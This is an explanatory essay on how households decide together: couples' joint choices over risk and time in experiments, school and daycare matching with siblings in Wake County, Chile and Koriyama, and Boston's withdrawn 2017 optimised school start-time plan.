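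Couples also broke the axioms that Harsanyi's theorem requires a group to obey. Among 34 couples, 94% preferred a certain £20 to a 60% chance of £40, but only 59% preferred a 50% chance of £20 to a 30% chance of £40. A couple that treats the money as shared shouldn't change its choice when both chances of winning are halved. Individuals make the same switch.

*The family under the microscope* (Munro, Bateman and McNally, 2008) reported on 116 couples, though 76 of them appear to be the earlier sample. In the other 40 couples, each partner did the separate tasks knowing that the other could see their answers. In 602 cases, both partners and the couple faced the same task, and all three choices agreed in only 281. Even when both partners had separately chosen the same option, on average 23% of couples then chose the other one together.

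These reversals are a problem for the collective model as well as the unitary one. If both partners rate X above Y, every weighted sum of their utilities does too, whatever the weights. But some reversals must be mistakes. To estimate how often people make them, Munro and colleagues included questions in which one option was plainly worse, and people chose the worse option 5% of the time. Suppose both partners prefer the same option, separately and jointly, but each of their three choices has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. Then about 5% of couples whose separate choices agree would reverse them when choosing together. With an error rate of 14.6%, the highest the paper considers, about 17% would. People probably make more errors when the options are close, and a couple that disagrees can appear to agree when one partner makes a mistake.

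The direction of the reversals is harder to explain by random error. Where one option was safer, 40 reversals went towards it and 15 went away from it. In three of the four tasks that Bateman and Munro compared, at least half of the separate choices were already for the safer option, so random errors should have produced about as many reversals away from it as towards it, or more.

One task in the 2008 paper tests whether couples add up each partner's individual prospects or treat the money as shared. Under option A, exactly one partner wins £20, and each is equally likely to be the winner. Under option B, there is a 60% chance that both win £20 and a 40% chance that neither does. Each partner has a 50% chance of winning under A and a 60% chance under B, so B is better for each partner considered separately, but only 4 of 34 couples chose it.

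This happens because one partner's win is worth more to the couple when the other has lost, since the household then has £20 instead of nothing. A weighted sum of the partners' utilities picks B whatever the weights if each utility depends only on that partner's own prize, but it can pick A if the utilities depend on both prizes. Most people choosing alone also avoided B, so their individual preferences already took both partners' prizes into account together.

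French couples behaved similarly in a 2010 experiment in Toulouse. Zheng, Couprie and Hopfensitz (2025), in *Collective risk-taking by couples*, asked 101 couples to choose between a gamble in which the partners won or lost together and one in which one partner's gain offset the other's loss. About 79% chose the second, which guaranteed the household a fixed total. The experimenters then changed that option so that one partner bore all the risk and the other bore none. In the most unequal version, the number of couples choosing it fell from 82 to 58. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to dislike of unequal risk. But the change also made the household's total uncertain, though still less risky than the alternative, so some of the drop may be ordinary caution.

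The greater caution of the Norfolk couples doesn't seem to be a general rule. Munro describes an experiment in which 100 Chinese student couples took more risk together than apart, and one in Peru in which joint choices resembled those of the more cautious partner. In an experiment with 64 couples in Paris, *Individual vs. Collective Behavior* found that couples' attitudes to risk lay between those of the two partners. Still, the published version of Munro's survey (2018) lists four recurring results, one of which is joint decisions that are not a convex combination of individual ones. A convex combination is a weighted average with no negative weights, so these decisions are not that kind of compromise between the partners.

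### Strange rankings from fixed weights

A household can look inconsistent even if its weights never change. Jackson and Yariv argue that combining the preferences of people who differ in impatience generally makes the group inconsistent over time. Munro explains their result with an example.

Suppose a wife values money the same whenever it comes, while her husband values it half as much for each year he has to wait. They must choose between £100 next year and £125 the year after, and they decide by averaging their valuations equally. Today the £100 is worth 75 on average and the £125 about 78, so they plan to wait. A year later the £100 is available immediately and is worth 100, while the £125 is worth about 94, so they take the £100. Their joint choice changes even though she always prefers to wait and he always prefers the £100. When both payments are at least a year away, the difference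 between them matters less to him than to her, so her preference decides. Once the £100 is available immediately, the difference matters more to him, so his preference decides.

The couple could stick to their original plan only by cutting the husband's weight to less than two-thirds of his wife's after a year. Otherwise, their ranking will change. A program that asked them in January and acted in December might therefore do something the household no longer wants, even though it had recorded everyone's preferences correctly.

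Real couples show some of this, but not uniformly. In a study of 164 rural Chinese couples that Munro reviews, about 81% had a discount rate between those of the two partners, and the rest were either more patient or less patient than both. Only 52% of the Paris couples were in between, and couples there were on the whole more patient than their members. Averaging can explain why a couple changes its plan, but not easily why it is more patient than either partner.

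Fixed weights can also lead to odd choices under risk. Aliyev (2026), in *Portfolio Choice of Spouses with Heterogeneous Risk Preferences over Shared Household Consumption*, considers a couple choosing between $5 worth of a shared good for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of $1 worth and a 10% chance of $60 worth. One partner is almost indifferent to risk, with a coefficient of risk aversion of 0.08. The couple gambles if the other partner's coefficient is also 0.08, takes the certain $5 worth if it is 0.8, and gambles again if it is 8, even though the second partner is then far more cautious.

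The reason is the scale of the utilities. The gamble raises the bold partner's utility by 0.90. It lowers the cautious partner's by 1.26 when the coefficient is 0.8, but by only 0.13 when it is 8, because the standard formula compresses the utilities of very cautious people. The cautious partner's objection therefore counts for less in the sum even though it is stronger in every ordinary sense. Aliyev proposes choosing the level of risk at which the amount one partner would pay to reduce it slightly equals the amount the other would want for accepting the reduction. Anyone who adds up family members' utilities from a formula like this has to make the scales comparable first.

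### Bargaining, error and hidden information

An odd joint choice may not reveal a preference that belongs to the couple, because couples also bargain over who gets their way. Munro describes an experiment in which 50 British couples chose between household goods and vouchers for outings, first separately and then together. When one partner won a disputed question, the other was more likely to win the next. A couple that takes turns can choose go-karting on Monday and refuse it on Tuesday even if neither partner's tastes change. Someone who saw only Tuesday's choice would misjudge the balance of power between them.

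Random answers can also be mistaken for power. In another of Munro's examples, a wife always prefers X, while her husband usually prefers Y but sometimes picks X by chance. He makes all the joint decisions and she has no say, but whenever he happens to pick X for both of them, she seems to have got her way. The more random his choices are, the more power she appears to have.

Couples can also redistribute money at home, which Munro calls the "undoing problem". If a woman can share her winnings with her partner afterwards, she may choose the option with the larger total regardless of who receives it, in which case we can't infer from her choice how much weight each partner has.

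Undoing can't explain experiments in which couples end up with less money than they could have had. In Uganda, experimenters gave 240 couples money that grew by 50% if they put it into a common pot, and most people kept some back. In a similar experiment with 1,200 Ethiopian couples, average contributions were at most 75% in every version. When 100 French couples played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, people defected against their spouse 27% of the time, compared with 57% against a stranger. Spouses cooperate much more than strangers do, but less reliably than the collective model's efficiency assumption requires.

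Partners sometimes don't know what the other will do. Saha (2026), in *Strategy and Coordination in Risky Household Decisions*, had 885 couples in rural Bangladesh each choose a lottery and share the combined winnings. Among those who chose first, only 27% of men and 22% of women correctly predicted their spouse's response. As a result, 23% of people took on more risk than they intended and 24% gave up profitable opportunities. Nearly 40% of the women and 35% of the men were also wrong about whether their spouse had saved anything in the past year. An outsider who saw only the resulting combination of lotteries might mistake it for the household's attitude to risk, although neither spouse had meant to choose that combination.

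The decisions couples make together are also a selective sample. *Who decides in the household when risk preferences conflict?* found that among 675 couples in rural Tanzania, spouses with different attitudes to risk were less likely to decide jointly. And "jointly" can mean several things. In another Tanzanian study, *Gender differences in perceptions of “joint” decision-making about spending money among couples*, 49 of 58 women and 52 of 58 men first said they made spending decisions together. Later in the interviews, both men and women acknowledged that the man usually had the final say.

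The Norfolk reversals are the best candidate for a preference that belongs to the couple, and hidden information doesn't explain them well. Partners predicted each other's choices correctly only 65% of the time, about as often as if they had assumed the other would choose the same as them. But they didn't consistently over- or underestimate each other's caution, so correcting their mistakes shouldn't have pushed the joint choices towards safety.

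Some participants mentioned a fear of recrimination. Someone who talks their partner into the gamble could be blamed if it fails. Wanting to avoid that blame would be an ordinary individual preference about a joint outcome that includes who argued for what. Munro and colleagues doubt this explanation because the shift towards safety was just as common among the 40 couples who could see each other's separate answers. But letting a partner see your answer is different from persuading them to share it, so blame could still matter more in a joint decision.

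Talking may also have changed the partners' minds. The experiment ended with the joint choice, so we can't tell whether the partners had persuaded each other or both still wanted the gamble. Asking each of them again in private immediately afterwards would help. If both still preferred the gamble but the couple kept choosing the safe option, neither persuasion nor a simple compromise between their tastes would explain it.

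## What happens when schools and daycares place siblings one at a time?

Unlike a couple choosing between two lotteries, a family choosing a school may not get the one it picks, because other families want the same places. Many school systems therefore collect ranked lists from families and use an algorithm to place every child at once. Most of the theory behind these algorithms treats each child as a separate applicant.

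State schools don't use prices to allocate popular places. Che, Grenet and He (2025) explain in *Allocating Students to Schools* that each school instead ranks its applicants by priority, which might depend on whether a child has a sibling at the school, lives nearby or did well in a test. An assignment is stable if no child would rather have no place than the one she got, no child prefers an empty place to her own, and no child has justified envy. A child has justified envy if she prefers a school that admitted someone with lower priority than hers.

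In 1962 David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published a way to find a stable assignment, called deferred acceptance:

1. Each child applies to the first school on her list. Each school provisionally holds the applicants with the highest priority, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest.
2. Each rejected child applies to the next school on her list. The schools compare these new applicants with the ones they already hold, keep those with the highest priority and reject the rest.
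3. Step 2 repeats until no school rejects anyone. The provisional places then become final.

Suppose school *a* has two places, and *b* and *c* have one each. Children 1 and 2 rank the schools *a*, *b*, *c*, while children 3 and 4 rank them *b*, *a*, *c*. The priority order is 4, 1, 2, 3 at *a* and 3, 4, 1, 2 at *b*. In the first round, *a* holds 1 and 2, and *b* holds 3 and rejects 4. Child 4 then applies to *a*, where she has the highest priority, so *a* drops child 2. Child 2 applies to *b*, is rejected, and ends up at *c*.

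Boston used to make each acceptance final immediately. In this example, *a* would have filled both its places in the first round, and child 4 would have ended up at *c* despite having the highest priority at *a*. She could have avoided this by pretending that *a* was her first choice. In a laboratory experiment that Che and colleagues cite, about 80% of people misreported their preferences under Boston's rule. Under deferred acceptance, nobody gains by lying, a property called strategy-proofness.

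*Matching with Couples Revisited* (2010) notes that deferred acceptance always gives a stable result when every applicant applies alone, because a school never has reason to reverse a rejection. It turns a child away only when children with higher priority hold all its places, and it replaces those children only with others of even higher priority. With siblings or couples, a school may reject one applicant to make room for another who then withdraws because her sibling or partner didn't get a place.

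### A couple and two jobs

Alvin Roth showed in 1984 that couples can make a stable result impossible. The smallest case has three doctors and two hospitals, h1 and h2, with one job each. Doctors 1 and 2 are a couple. They want doctor 1 at h1 and doctor 2 at h2, and would rather both have no job than accept any other arrangement. Doctor 3 is single, prefers h1 to h2, and prefers either to no job. Hospital h1 ranks doctor 1 above doctor 3, and h2 ranks doctor 3 above doctor 2.

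We can check every possible matching. Someone blocks a matching if they could do better with hospitals that would be willing to take them:

| Matching | Who blocks it |
|---|---|
| The couple have both jobs, 3 has none | Doctor 3, because h2 ranks 3 above 2 |
| 3 is at h2, h1 is empty | Doctor 3, who prefers h1 and can have its empty job |
| 3 is at h1, h2 is empty | The couple, because h1 ranks 1 above 3 and h2 has an empty job |
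| Nobody has a job | Doctor 3, and also the couple |
| Anything else that employs 1 or 2 | The couple, who would both rather go without |

The first three matchings form a loop. If the couple have both jobs, doctor 3 takes h2 from doctor 2. The couple want both jobs or neither, so doctor 1 then leaves h1, and doctor 3 moves to h1. That frees h2, so the couple take both jobs again.

If doctors 1 and 2 had to apply separately, deferred acceptance would finish, assigning doctor 1 to h1 and doctor 3 to h2 and leaving doctor 2 without a job. This matching is stable when the doctors are treated as individuals, but the couple would refuse it.

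*Fairness and Non-wastefulness in Matching with Siblings and Initial Enrollments* (Aziz, Csáji and colleagues, 2026) separates two conditions that cannot always both be met: fairness, which rules out justified complaints against other applicants, and non-wastefulness, which rules out leaving a place empty when someone could use it. Giving the couple both jobs wastes nothing but is unfair to doctor 3. Putting doctor 3 at h2 is fair, because the couple have no claim on that job, but it leaves h1 empty although doctor 3 wants it. For daycare places with siblings, the paper proves that deciding whether any assignment meets both conditions is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

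### Why stable results often exist anyway

The American medical match, which assigns new doctors to hospitals, lets couples apply together. Roth and Elliott Peranson examined it in the 1990s and found a stable result in every year they looked at. Later, Fuhito Kojima, Parag Pathak and Roth proved that if couples are rare and lists are short, the chance that a stable result exists approaches 1 as the market grows. A doctor who loses a job to a couple in a small market may take the only other job the couple need, but this is less likely in a large market, where the chain of rejections usually ends at another hospital with an unfilled job.

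Siblings are much more common in school choice than couples are in the medical match. In *Family ties*, Dur, Morrill and Phan (2022) compare the medical match with the magnet schools of Wake County, North Carolina, which are state schools that children apply to from across the county. Couples were 4.1% of applicants in the medical match, which had 3,755 hospitals, while children with siblings were 19.5% of applicants in Wake County, which had 38 magnet schools. In each school year from 2015 to 2018, no assignment there could keep siblings together without causing justified envy. The medical match is therefore weak evidence that school systems will avoid this problem.

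Another reply restricts what couples may want. Bettina Klaus and Flip Klijn proved in 2005 that a stable result exists if couples have weakly responsive preferences. Roughly, a couple must be better off whenever one partner gets a better job and the other's job stays the same. The couple in the example break this condition because h2 is an improvement for doctor 2 only if doctor 1 has h1. Ana and Ben's parents break it too. The condition therefore restores stability by excluding the linked preferences that cause instability. Even with this restriction, a stable result may not exist when hospitals have several jobs. *Stability in Many-to-One Matching with Couples having Responsive Preferences* (2025) gives an example with just one hospital, two jobs and four doctors in which no matching is stable.

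Zhaohong Sun and co-authors developed a definition of stability for Japanese daycares, where a city gives each child one priority score for all facilities. Each facility has a cutoff for each age group, which is the lowest score among the admitted children if the group is full and zero if it has free places. In the 2024 version, a family blocks an assignment if it prefers another combination of places and each of its children meets the cutoff for their place in it. Families may rank combinations in any way.

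This definition doesn't guarantee a stable result either, but Sun, Takenami and colleagues found one in all five data sets they tried, from three municipalities, in *Daycare Matching in Japan* (2022). Sun and two co-authors proved in 2025 that stable results are very likely in large markets if facilities rank children similarly.

Even when all hospitals use the same ranking, a stable matching may not exist. In the example, there is none if both hospitals rank the doctors 1, 3, 2, but there is one if the couple are next to each other in the ranking. With the order 1, 2, 3, the couple get both jobs. With 3, 1, 2, doctor 3 gets h1, and the couple rank too low to displace doctor 3. Daycare scores depend partly on the parents' work, so siblings are probably often close together in the ranking. But siblings of different ages compete against different children, so a daycare can still have room for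 only one of them.

### Wake County and Chile

Wake County promises to place siblings at the same magnet school or give neither a place, as long as their parents submit the same list for both. Dur and colleagues point out that ordinary justified envy no longer makes sense under this promise. Suppose a school has one place in each of two grades. A girl has the highest priority in the upper grade, but her younger brother has the lowest in his. If the school admits both, it passes over a child with higher priority than the brother, and if it rejects both, it passes over the girl.

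Their replacement, called suitability, allows children to object only as whole families. The objecting group must be at least as large as the group it would replace, and each child it replaces must have lower priority than the child taking the place. In the example, the school can either take the siblings or turn them away without violating suitability. So suitability doesn't determine who should get the places when two siblings have very different priorities.

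Dur and colleagues also give a strategy-proof algorithm that always finds a suitable assignment, as long as no family has twins or more than two children applying. It runs deferred acceptance one grade at a time, for example from the oldest to the youngest. Before a school tentatively accepts any applicants for a grade, it rejects those whose younger siblings wouldn't fit in their own grade. When it admits an older child, it automatically admits the younger one too.

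They compared the new algorithm with ordinary deferred acceptance, which places each grade separately, using the 2018–2019 applications from 6,994 children, 1,361 of whom had siblings applying. Deferred acceptance split 171 children from their siblings, while the new algorithm split nine, all of them twins. The new algorithm also placed more children at the same school as a sibling (664 instead of 621), but it created 18 cases of justified envy.

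The guarantee rules out a split, however good the two schools are. Parents who dislike splits but would accept one for a much better school can apply separately, but then they lose the guarantee.

Chile's national school choice system gives no priority to children who live near a school, and the state provides almost no school transport, so parents have to get their children to school themselves. For that reason, Correa, Epstein and colleagues (2022), in *School Choice in Chile*, wanted to keep siblings together, but they found that a stable assignment may not exist even with two schools and four students. Ranking combinations of schools would also be a lot of work for families, since three children and three schools make 27 combinations.

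They chose instead to ask for one list per child and whether the family wants the children together. The system places children in the highest grade first and works down. If an older child gets a school on a younger sibling's list, that school moves to the top of the younger child's list, and the younger child gets sibling priority there. *Overlapping Reserves without a Common Priority* (2026) describes the same option. Its reconstruction of the system, which includes these adjustments, matches the published result for each of about 3.8 million applications.

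This procedure gives a stable result if families put the older child's school first and then want the younger one to follow. Correa and colleagues argue that many Chilean families think this way, because the quality of a secondary school affects a student's chances at university, while younger children depend more on others for transport. The procedure doesn't work for a family that would move the older child to keep the two together. If Ana is the older child and school A has room for her but not for Ben, the system sends Ana to A and Ben to B, even if both could have gone to B.

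In 2018 Chilean families made 10,301 of these joint applications, and 65.3% of them got all the siblings into the same school. Simulations suggest that moving the older child's school up the list increased the number of fully successful applications by more than 8%.

Sibling priority affects many other applicants too. According to *Justifiable Priority Violations* (2026), it ranked second in the 2025 round, after already being enrolled at the school and ahead of having a parent on the staff. *Rules, Choice, and Chance* (2026) reports that 15% of Chile's 124,492 high-school applicants in the 2024–2025 cycle had sibling priority for at least one programme they ranked.

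### Koriyama's form

Wake County and Chile both fix in advance how much togetherness matters. In Koriyama, which has about 328,000 people, the application form asks families a little more, and Kuno and colleagues used the answers to estimate what a split costs them. About 1,400 children apply for daycare there each year. Parents list up to ten facilities for each child. If they are applying for several children, they also state two conditions: whether the children must go to the same facility (joint or split), and whether the family wants places for all of them or none (full or partial). In 2025, children applying at the same time as a sibling were divided like this:

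| Conditions | What a family with two children accepts, besides no new places | Share of children |
|---|---|---|
| Joint, full | Both at the same daycare | 54.2% |
| Joint, partial | Both at the same daycare, or a place for only one | 19.1% |
| Split, full | Both placed, together or apart | 10.5% |
| Split, partial | Any placement from the lists | 16.2% |

73.3% of these children came from families that ruled out a split. Families with a child already in daycare also strongly preferred to keep siblings together. The older child's daycare was the first choice listed for 94.3% of the younger siblings applying, and the only choice for 63.0%. Some of these parents may have liked a daycare they already knew, but listing only one is risky if the alternative is no place at all.

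Parents can't express every preference on the form. Those who allow a split can't say whether they would rather have the children at A and B or both at B, or that they would accept a split only between two daycares on the same street. They can describe such wishes in a free-text box, but only two of the 128 households applying for two children in 2025 used it to state a more flexible ranking.

The system fills the gaps with a fixed rule. After removing the combinations that the family has ruled out, it ranks the rest by how many children get a place, and then by how many are placed together. Next, it multiplies the children's list positions and ranks the smaller product higher. If there is still a tie, it uses the older child's list.

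If both children list the same ten daycares in the same order and their parents allow a split, the system assumes the parents would rather have both children at their tenth choice than one at the first and the other at the second. If both lists contain only A and B, the order of the younger child's list doesn't affect how the system ranks the combinations that place both children. Ana and Ben's parents would happen to get the right ranking, but parents who barely minded a split would get the same one.

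### What a split costs

Kuno and colleagues based their estimates mainly on where the children ended up. If the assignment is stable, each family got its favourite among all the combinations that its children's scores allowed. We can then treat the result as if the family had chosen from its own menu. The model splits a family's utility from each combination into a predictable part, *V*, and some random variation in taste. The probability that a family chooses combination δ from its menu is

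P(δ) = exp(V(δ)) / Σ exp(V(δ′))

where the sum covers everything on the menu. The estimation looks for the weights on distance, splitting and so on that best explain the actual placements.

Placements alone can't fully distinguish a dislike of splitting siblings from a liking for one daycare, since both lead parents to send two children to the same place. The model therefore also uses the application forms. It assumes that parents who demand a joint placement prefer no new places to any split between the daycares they listed, and that parents who allow a split prefer it to no new places. It also uses the similarity of the two children's lists to estimate how strongly a family's tastes apply to both children.

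The 2025 sample had 1,273 households. The split penalty of 4.61 kilometres from the first section is the estimated utility lost to a split (4.526 units) divided by the utility lost per kilometre of commuting (0.981). It is about twice the average commute of 2.27 kilometres. The standard error on the utility lost to a split is 1.279, so penalties from roughly 2 to 7 kilometres are plausible. The 4.61 figure applies to households where the mother has no job and neither parent is on leave. For an employed mother who isn't on leave, the estimate is about 4.0 kilometres, though the difference is well within the margin of error.

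The estimate of how much parents dislike splits could also be too high. The city's rule places siblings together whenever it can, even when their parents allow a split and might prefer one. Kuno and colleagues assume that the resulting assignment is stable according to what families really want, not just what they put on the forms. If some families got a joint placement that they liked less than an available split, the model would wrongly count the effect of the city's rule as dislike of splits. But this error can't explain why most parents ruled out splits on the form.

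The researchers also fitted a model that treats every child as a separate household. Its estimated penalty for each kilometre was 0.817, about 17% lower. To see why, suppose a daycare 1 kilometre from home has a place for only one of two siblings, and a second daycare, 2 kilometres further along the same road, has places for both. The parents would drive 3 kilometres whether they used both daycares or only the far one, so they choose the far one and avoid the split. In the separate-child model, this looks like a child who could have gone to a daycare 1 kilometre away but went to one 3 kilometres away. That lowers the estimated penalty for distance, even though the parents chose the farther daycare to keep their children together.

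When parents keep both children at home rather than send them to different daycares, the same model can also underestimate how much they value daycare. They may value it highly, but only if both children can go to the same one.

### Who gives up places

Koriyama changed its scoring for admissions from 2024 onward. Before that, siblings applying together got no extra points, and a child with a sibling already enrolled got 25. Kuno and colleagues simulated several alternatives, and the city chose 160 points for both groups. It later raised this to 200 for same-age siblings applying together. A score of 430, typical for a child without siblings whose parents both work full-time and are using parental leave, fell from the 57th percentile to the 39th.

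The raw figures don't show the effect clearly. Among children applying with a sibling, the share placed together was 62% in 2023, 59% in 2024 and 77% in 2025. The number of free places changed over those years, and the city also switched to a new algorithm in 2025. Kuno and colleagues therefore compared the actual 2025 assignment with a simulated one that used the old points. The gains and losses are in kilometres of commuting per household:

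| Households applying for | Number | Average change | Average change if the model ignores the coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two children at once | 128 | +1.214 | +0.883 |
| One child, with a sibling already enrolled | 211 | −0.147 | −0.082 |
| One child, without siblings | 934 | −0.089 | −0.056 |
| All | 1,273 | +0.032 | +0.034 |

A model that ignores the coupling between siblings' placements understates the reform's gain for families applying for two children by about 27%. It also understates the losses of the other two groups, and these errors nearly cancel in the overall average. A city that looked only at that average would not notice that the model underestimates how much the reform took from some families and gave to others.

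The siblings gained mainly by getting places their parents were willing to accept. Reducing splits accounted for only 0.039 of the 1.214-kilometre gain. Few splits happened under the old rules, since most of these parents would have refused one anyway.

Most of the gain for families applying for two children came from making other families worse off. Multiplying the average changes by the number of households gives a total gain of about 155 kilometres for families applying for two children and a total loss of about 114 kilometres for the other two groups. Among families with only one child, 17 lost a place and 8 gained one, and those who lost a place were worse off by an average of 2.9 kilometres. Families with a child already enrolled were worse off partly because their younger children more often ended up at a different daycare. The reform removed the 25-point lead these families had over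 siblings applying together.

According to the model, the city could raise average welfare further by giving siblings much more priority, with 345 points for those applying together and 370 for those with a sibling already enrolled. Compared with 160 points each, this would raise the share of simultaneous applicants placed together from 76.6% to 85.2%. But the share of children without siblings who get a place, which was 78.5% under the old rules and 77.1% with 160 points, would fall to 75.6%. The welfare calculation treats a kilometre as equally valuable to every family, and a city that cares more about giving each family at least one place could reasonably give siblings much less priority than this.

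These simulations assume everyone's application stays the same, but parents might fill in the form differently if the points changed. Two of the three researchers also work for CyberAgent, the company that supplies the city's algorithm, and they advised the city on the reform. The figures could still be right, but other researchers can't easily check them because the data are confidential.

Britain's schools watchdog similarly warned in 2013 that giving siblings top priority could disadvantage first-born children. Some of their families later benefit from the priority when a second child applies, but families with only one child never do.

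Chile found a way to help siblings without this drawback. Schools there use lotteries to choose between children with equal priority, and Correa and colleagues proposed drawing lots for families before ordering the children within each family. In their example, with two schools and one place per grade at each, this raises the chance that two siblings end up together from 1/2 to 2/3, or from 3/4 to 5/6 if the family also asks for a joint placement. As long as no family has two children applying to the same grade, each child has the same chance in the lottery as before, but siblings tend to win or lose together. Koriyama can't do this under its current rules because it breaks ties by criteria such as parents' working hours, not by lot.

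## Why did Boston's optimised school timetable fail with families, and what did San Francisco change?

Koriyama at least asks parents on its daycare form whether their children must go to the same place. When Boston Public Schools drew up new hours for its 125 schools, it asked parents to rate start times one at a time. The district published the new times in December 2017 and dropped them about two weeks later because they disrupted family schedules too much. Simpler explanations fit most of the protests just as well as a failure to consider couplings.

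The district wanted high schools to start later because teenagers find it hard to fall asleep early. It also wanted elementary schools to finish earlier so that young children could get home in daylight. It couldn't open every school at 8:30, because each bus serves several schools in turn. *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) explains that opening them all at once would have raised transport costs dramatically.

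### A cost for every pair of schools

Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, describe the model behind the plan. It gives each school S a start time t and looks for the times that minimise

total cost = Σ c(S, t) + Σ c(S, t, S′, t′)

The first sum covers every school, and c(S, t) is the cost of opening school S at time t. For example, the district can set a high cost for opening a high school at 7:30. The second sum covers pairs of schools, and its costs depend on both start times. The district decides how much weight these costs give to each of its aims.

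Buses are the main reason for the pairwise costs. If a bus can drop off one school's pupils and then collect another's, the model gives that pair of trips a bonus. The bonus is 1 if the second trip can start immediately, and it falls steadily to 0 as the gap between trips grows to a set limit. With a 30-minute limit, a 10-minute gap gives a bonus of two-thirds. For each pair of schools, the model adds up these bonuses and subtracts the total from the cost. An extra term stops start times from bunching in the middle of the morning.

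The researchers knew from their work on bus routes that the best choice for each part may be a bad choice overall. In simulated districts, they prepared two sets of routes for each school and chose among them for the whole district at once. This used 20% fewer buses than preparing only one set per school.

A pairwise cost could also represent a family with children at two schools. Suppose Ana is now at high school and finishes at 1:40, so she can collect Ben from elementary school at 4:10. Their parents would like Ana's school to start and finish later, so that she gets more sleep, and they value this at 3. They would like Ben's to finish earlier, and value that at 2. But if Ana finishes at 2:50 and Ben at 1:55, nobody can collect him, which costs the family 6:

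| Ana finishes | Ben finishes | Value to the family |
|---|---|---|
| 1:40, as now | 4:10, as now | 0 |
| 2:50 | 4:10, as now | 3 |
| 1:40, as now | 1:55 | 2 |
| 2:50 | 1:55 | 3 + 2 − 6 = −1 |

The test from the first section gives −1 + 0 − 3 − 2 = −6. Either change alone would help the family, but both together would leave it worse off than no change. To put this into the model, the district would add a penalty of 6 per such family to that pair of schools at that pair of times. Forty families would add 240, and the program would choose the combination only if it brought larger gains elsewhere.

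Adding these terms wouldn't have made the optimisation harder, since the model's objective already includes a term for every pair of schools. They can also capture the time between the first and last morning bells for a family with children at three schools, because that time is half the sum of the three pairwise gaps. They couldn't represent a problem that arises only at one particular combination of three start times.

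The paper's technical appendix lists other uses for pairwise costs. They can keep partner schools' hours close enough for joint sports, stagger the hours of schools whose students might fight, and even out satisfaction between neighbourhoods. In Boston, the researchers also stopped large neighbouring high schools from finishing at the same time, to avoid unsafe situations at transit stops. Neither the paper nor the appendix includes a cost for families with children at different schools.

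### What Boston asked parents

The district's survey couldn't have supplied the numbers for such a cost. Boston Public Schools' *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017) reports answers from 6,365 parents on behalf of about 7,500 students, so some parents must have answered for more than one child. Parents scored how they felt about each start time "for you or your student", at every quarter-hour from 7:00 to 9:30, on a scale from 1 to 7. Ana and Ben's parents could truthfully have given high scores to a later start for her and an earlier one for him, and the district couldn't have known that they didn't want both at once.

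The survey could still reflect how a child's school hours fit with a parent's job. A father who works nights might rate a 9:30 start a 7 because it lets him see his children in the morning. The school district doesn't decide his shifts, so he can treat them as fixed when he rates each start time.

But the researchers lost some of this information when they rescaled each person's scores so that the favourite time became 1 and the least favourite 0. Rescaling stops people who give high scores to everything from distorting the results, but it also hides how much the choice matters to each person. If 7:15 is a parent's least favourite start, it counts as 0 whether they would find it mildly annoying or have to give up a job. The researchers then averaged the scores by school, with parents counting twice as much as staff.

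These averages mattered little because parents disagreed so much. At one large elementary school, 76 parents answered, and every start time had at least one parent who liked it and one who disliked it. Bertsimas and colleagues also calculated that each extra point of satisfaction could require dozens more buses and cost tens of millions of dollars. The district instead pursued broader aims, such as later start times for high schools and better hours for schools with many special-education students. So even a survey that asked about combinations would have changed the plan only if officials had given the answers more weight.

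### Two weeks in December

The Boston School Committee unanimously approved the new policy on 6 December 2017. The proposed times would have cut the share of high-school students starting before 8:00 from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 from 33% to 15%. The researchers estimated that the plan would free up to $18 million for classrooms.

Boston's optimised timetable would have changed the hours of 105 schools, or 84% of them. According to WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back*, 17 schools, mostly for younger children, would have opened at least two hours earlier, and five at least two hours later. At the Mendell Elementary School, the day would have ended at 1:55 instead of 4:10.

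More than 8,000 people signed a petition against the plan, and on 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the new times. In a letter quoted in Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community*, Chang wrote that the new times "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". Boston kept the new bus routes but gave up on the new hours, though Bertsimas and colleagues call the withdrawal a delay.

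### Were missed couplings to blame?

The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* describes families with children of different ages who would have needed 90 minutes to get everyone off to school, with up to three bus schedules to manage. It suggests that the researchers might have won more support by rerunning the program with more weight on stability, especially for families with children at different schools. The pairwise costs would have let them make that change.

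But none of the parents quoted by WBUR or the Mission Hill Gazette mentions having children at different schools. Jane Miller, who started the petition, had three children at the same elementary school, which would have opened at 7:15 instead of 9:30. She had chosen the school partly because their father worked nights and spent the mornings with them. Patrick Banfield had a son at the Mendell, and both parents worked. He worried about the cost of after-school care, and about a five-year-old spending 11 hours a day at school. In GBH's *Boston Public School Parents Unhappy About New Start Times* (2017), the former state education secretary Paul Reville says that schools also serve as daycare centres.

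These are also couplings, but they link children's school hours to adults' jobs, and parents could have taken those jobs into account when they rated each start time. Reporters may have picked the most striking stories, so we can't use their articles to estimate how many families had clashes between siblings' school hours.

Parents at the Henderson School overwhelmingly preferred a start between 8:00 and 8:30, according to WBUR. The plan moved the school's start from 8:30 to 7:15. In this case at least, better questions wouldn't have helped, because the district already knew what parents wanted and the plan overrode it.

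The size of the changes can also explain how parents could support the district's goals but reject the plan. Banfield said that other Mendell parents remembered only general questions, such as whether they would like an earlier start. Their school opened at 9:30, so many would say yes without wanting a 7:15 start. Ana and Ben's parents would have done the same for a different reason, so we can't tell from the reversal alone whether a coupling caused it.

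It is just as hard to tell whether parents objected to the size of the changes or to the early hours. GBH's *Parents Demand District Ditch Early Classes for Elementary Students* (2017) reports that just under half of elementary pupils in each racial group would have started before 8:00. At most of the schools facing the biggest shifts, young children would also have had to get up very early. Protests at the five schools moving two hours later would have suggested that parents minded the size of the change as well as the early hour, but the news reports don't break down the opposition by school.

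Weak consultation probably made these problems worse. The district held 17 community meetings and set up a website, but families saw their schools' new times only after the committee had approved the policy. Ito, in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, argues that the benefits sounded vague to parents, who could see exactly how their own mornings would change. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, attribute the failure to stakeholders feeling excluded. Consultation could also have revealed that siblings' school hours clashed, so this explanation partly overlaps with the failure to account for links between siblings' schedules. The Regulatory Review acknowledges that too many families might have found the changes unacceptable however well the district had explained them.

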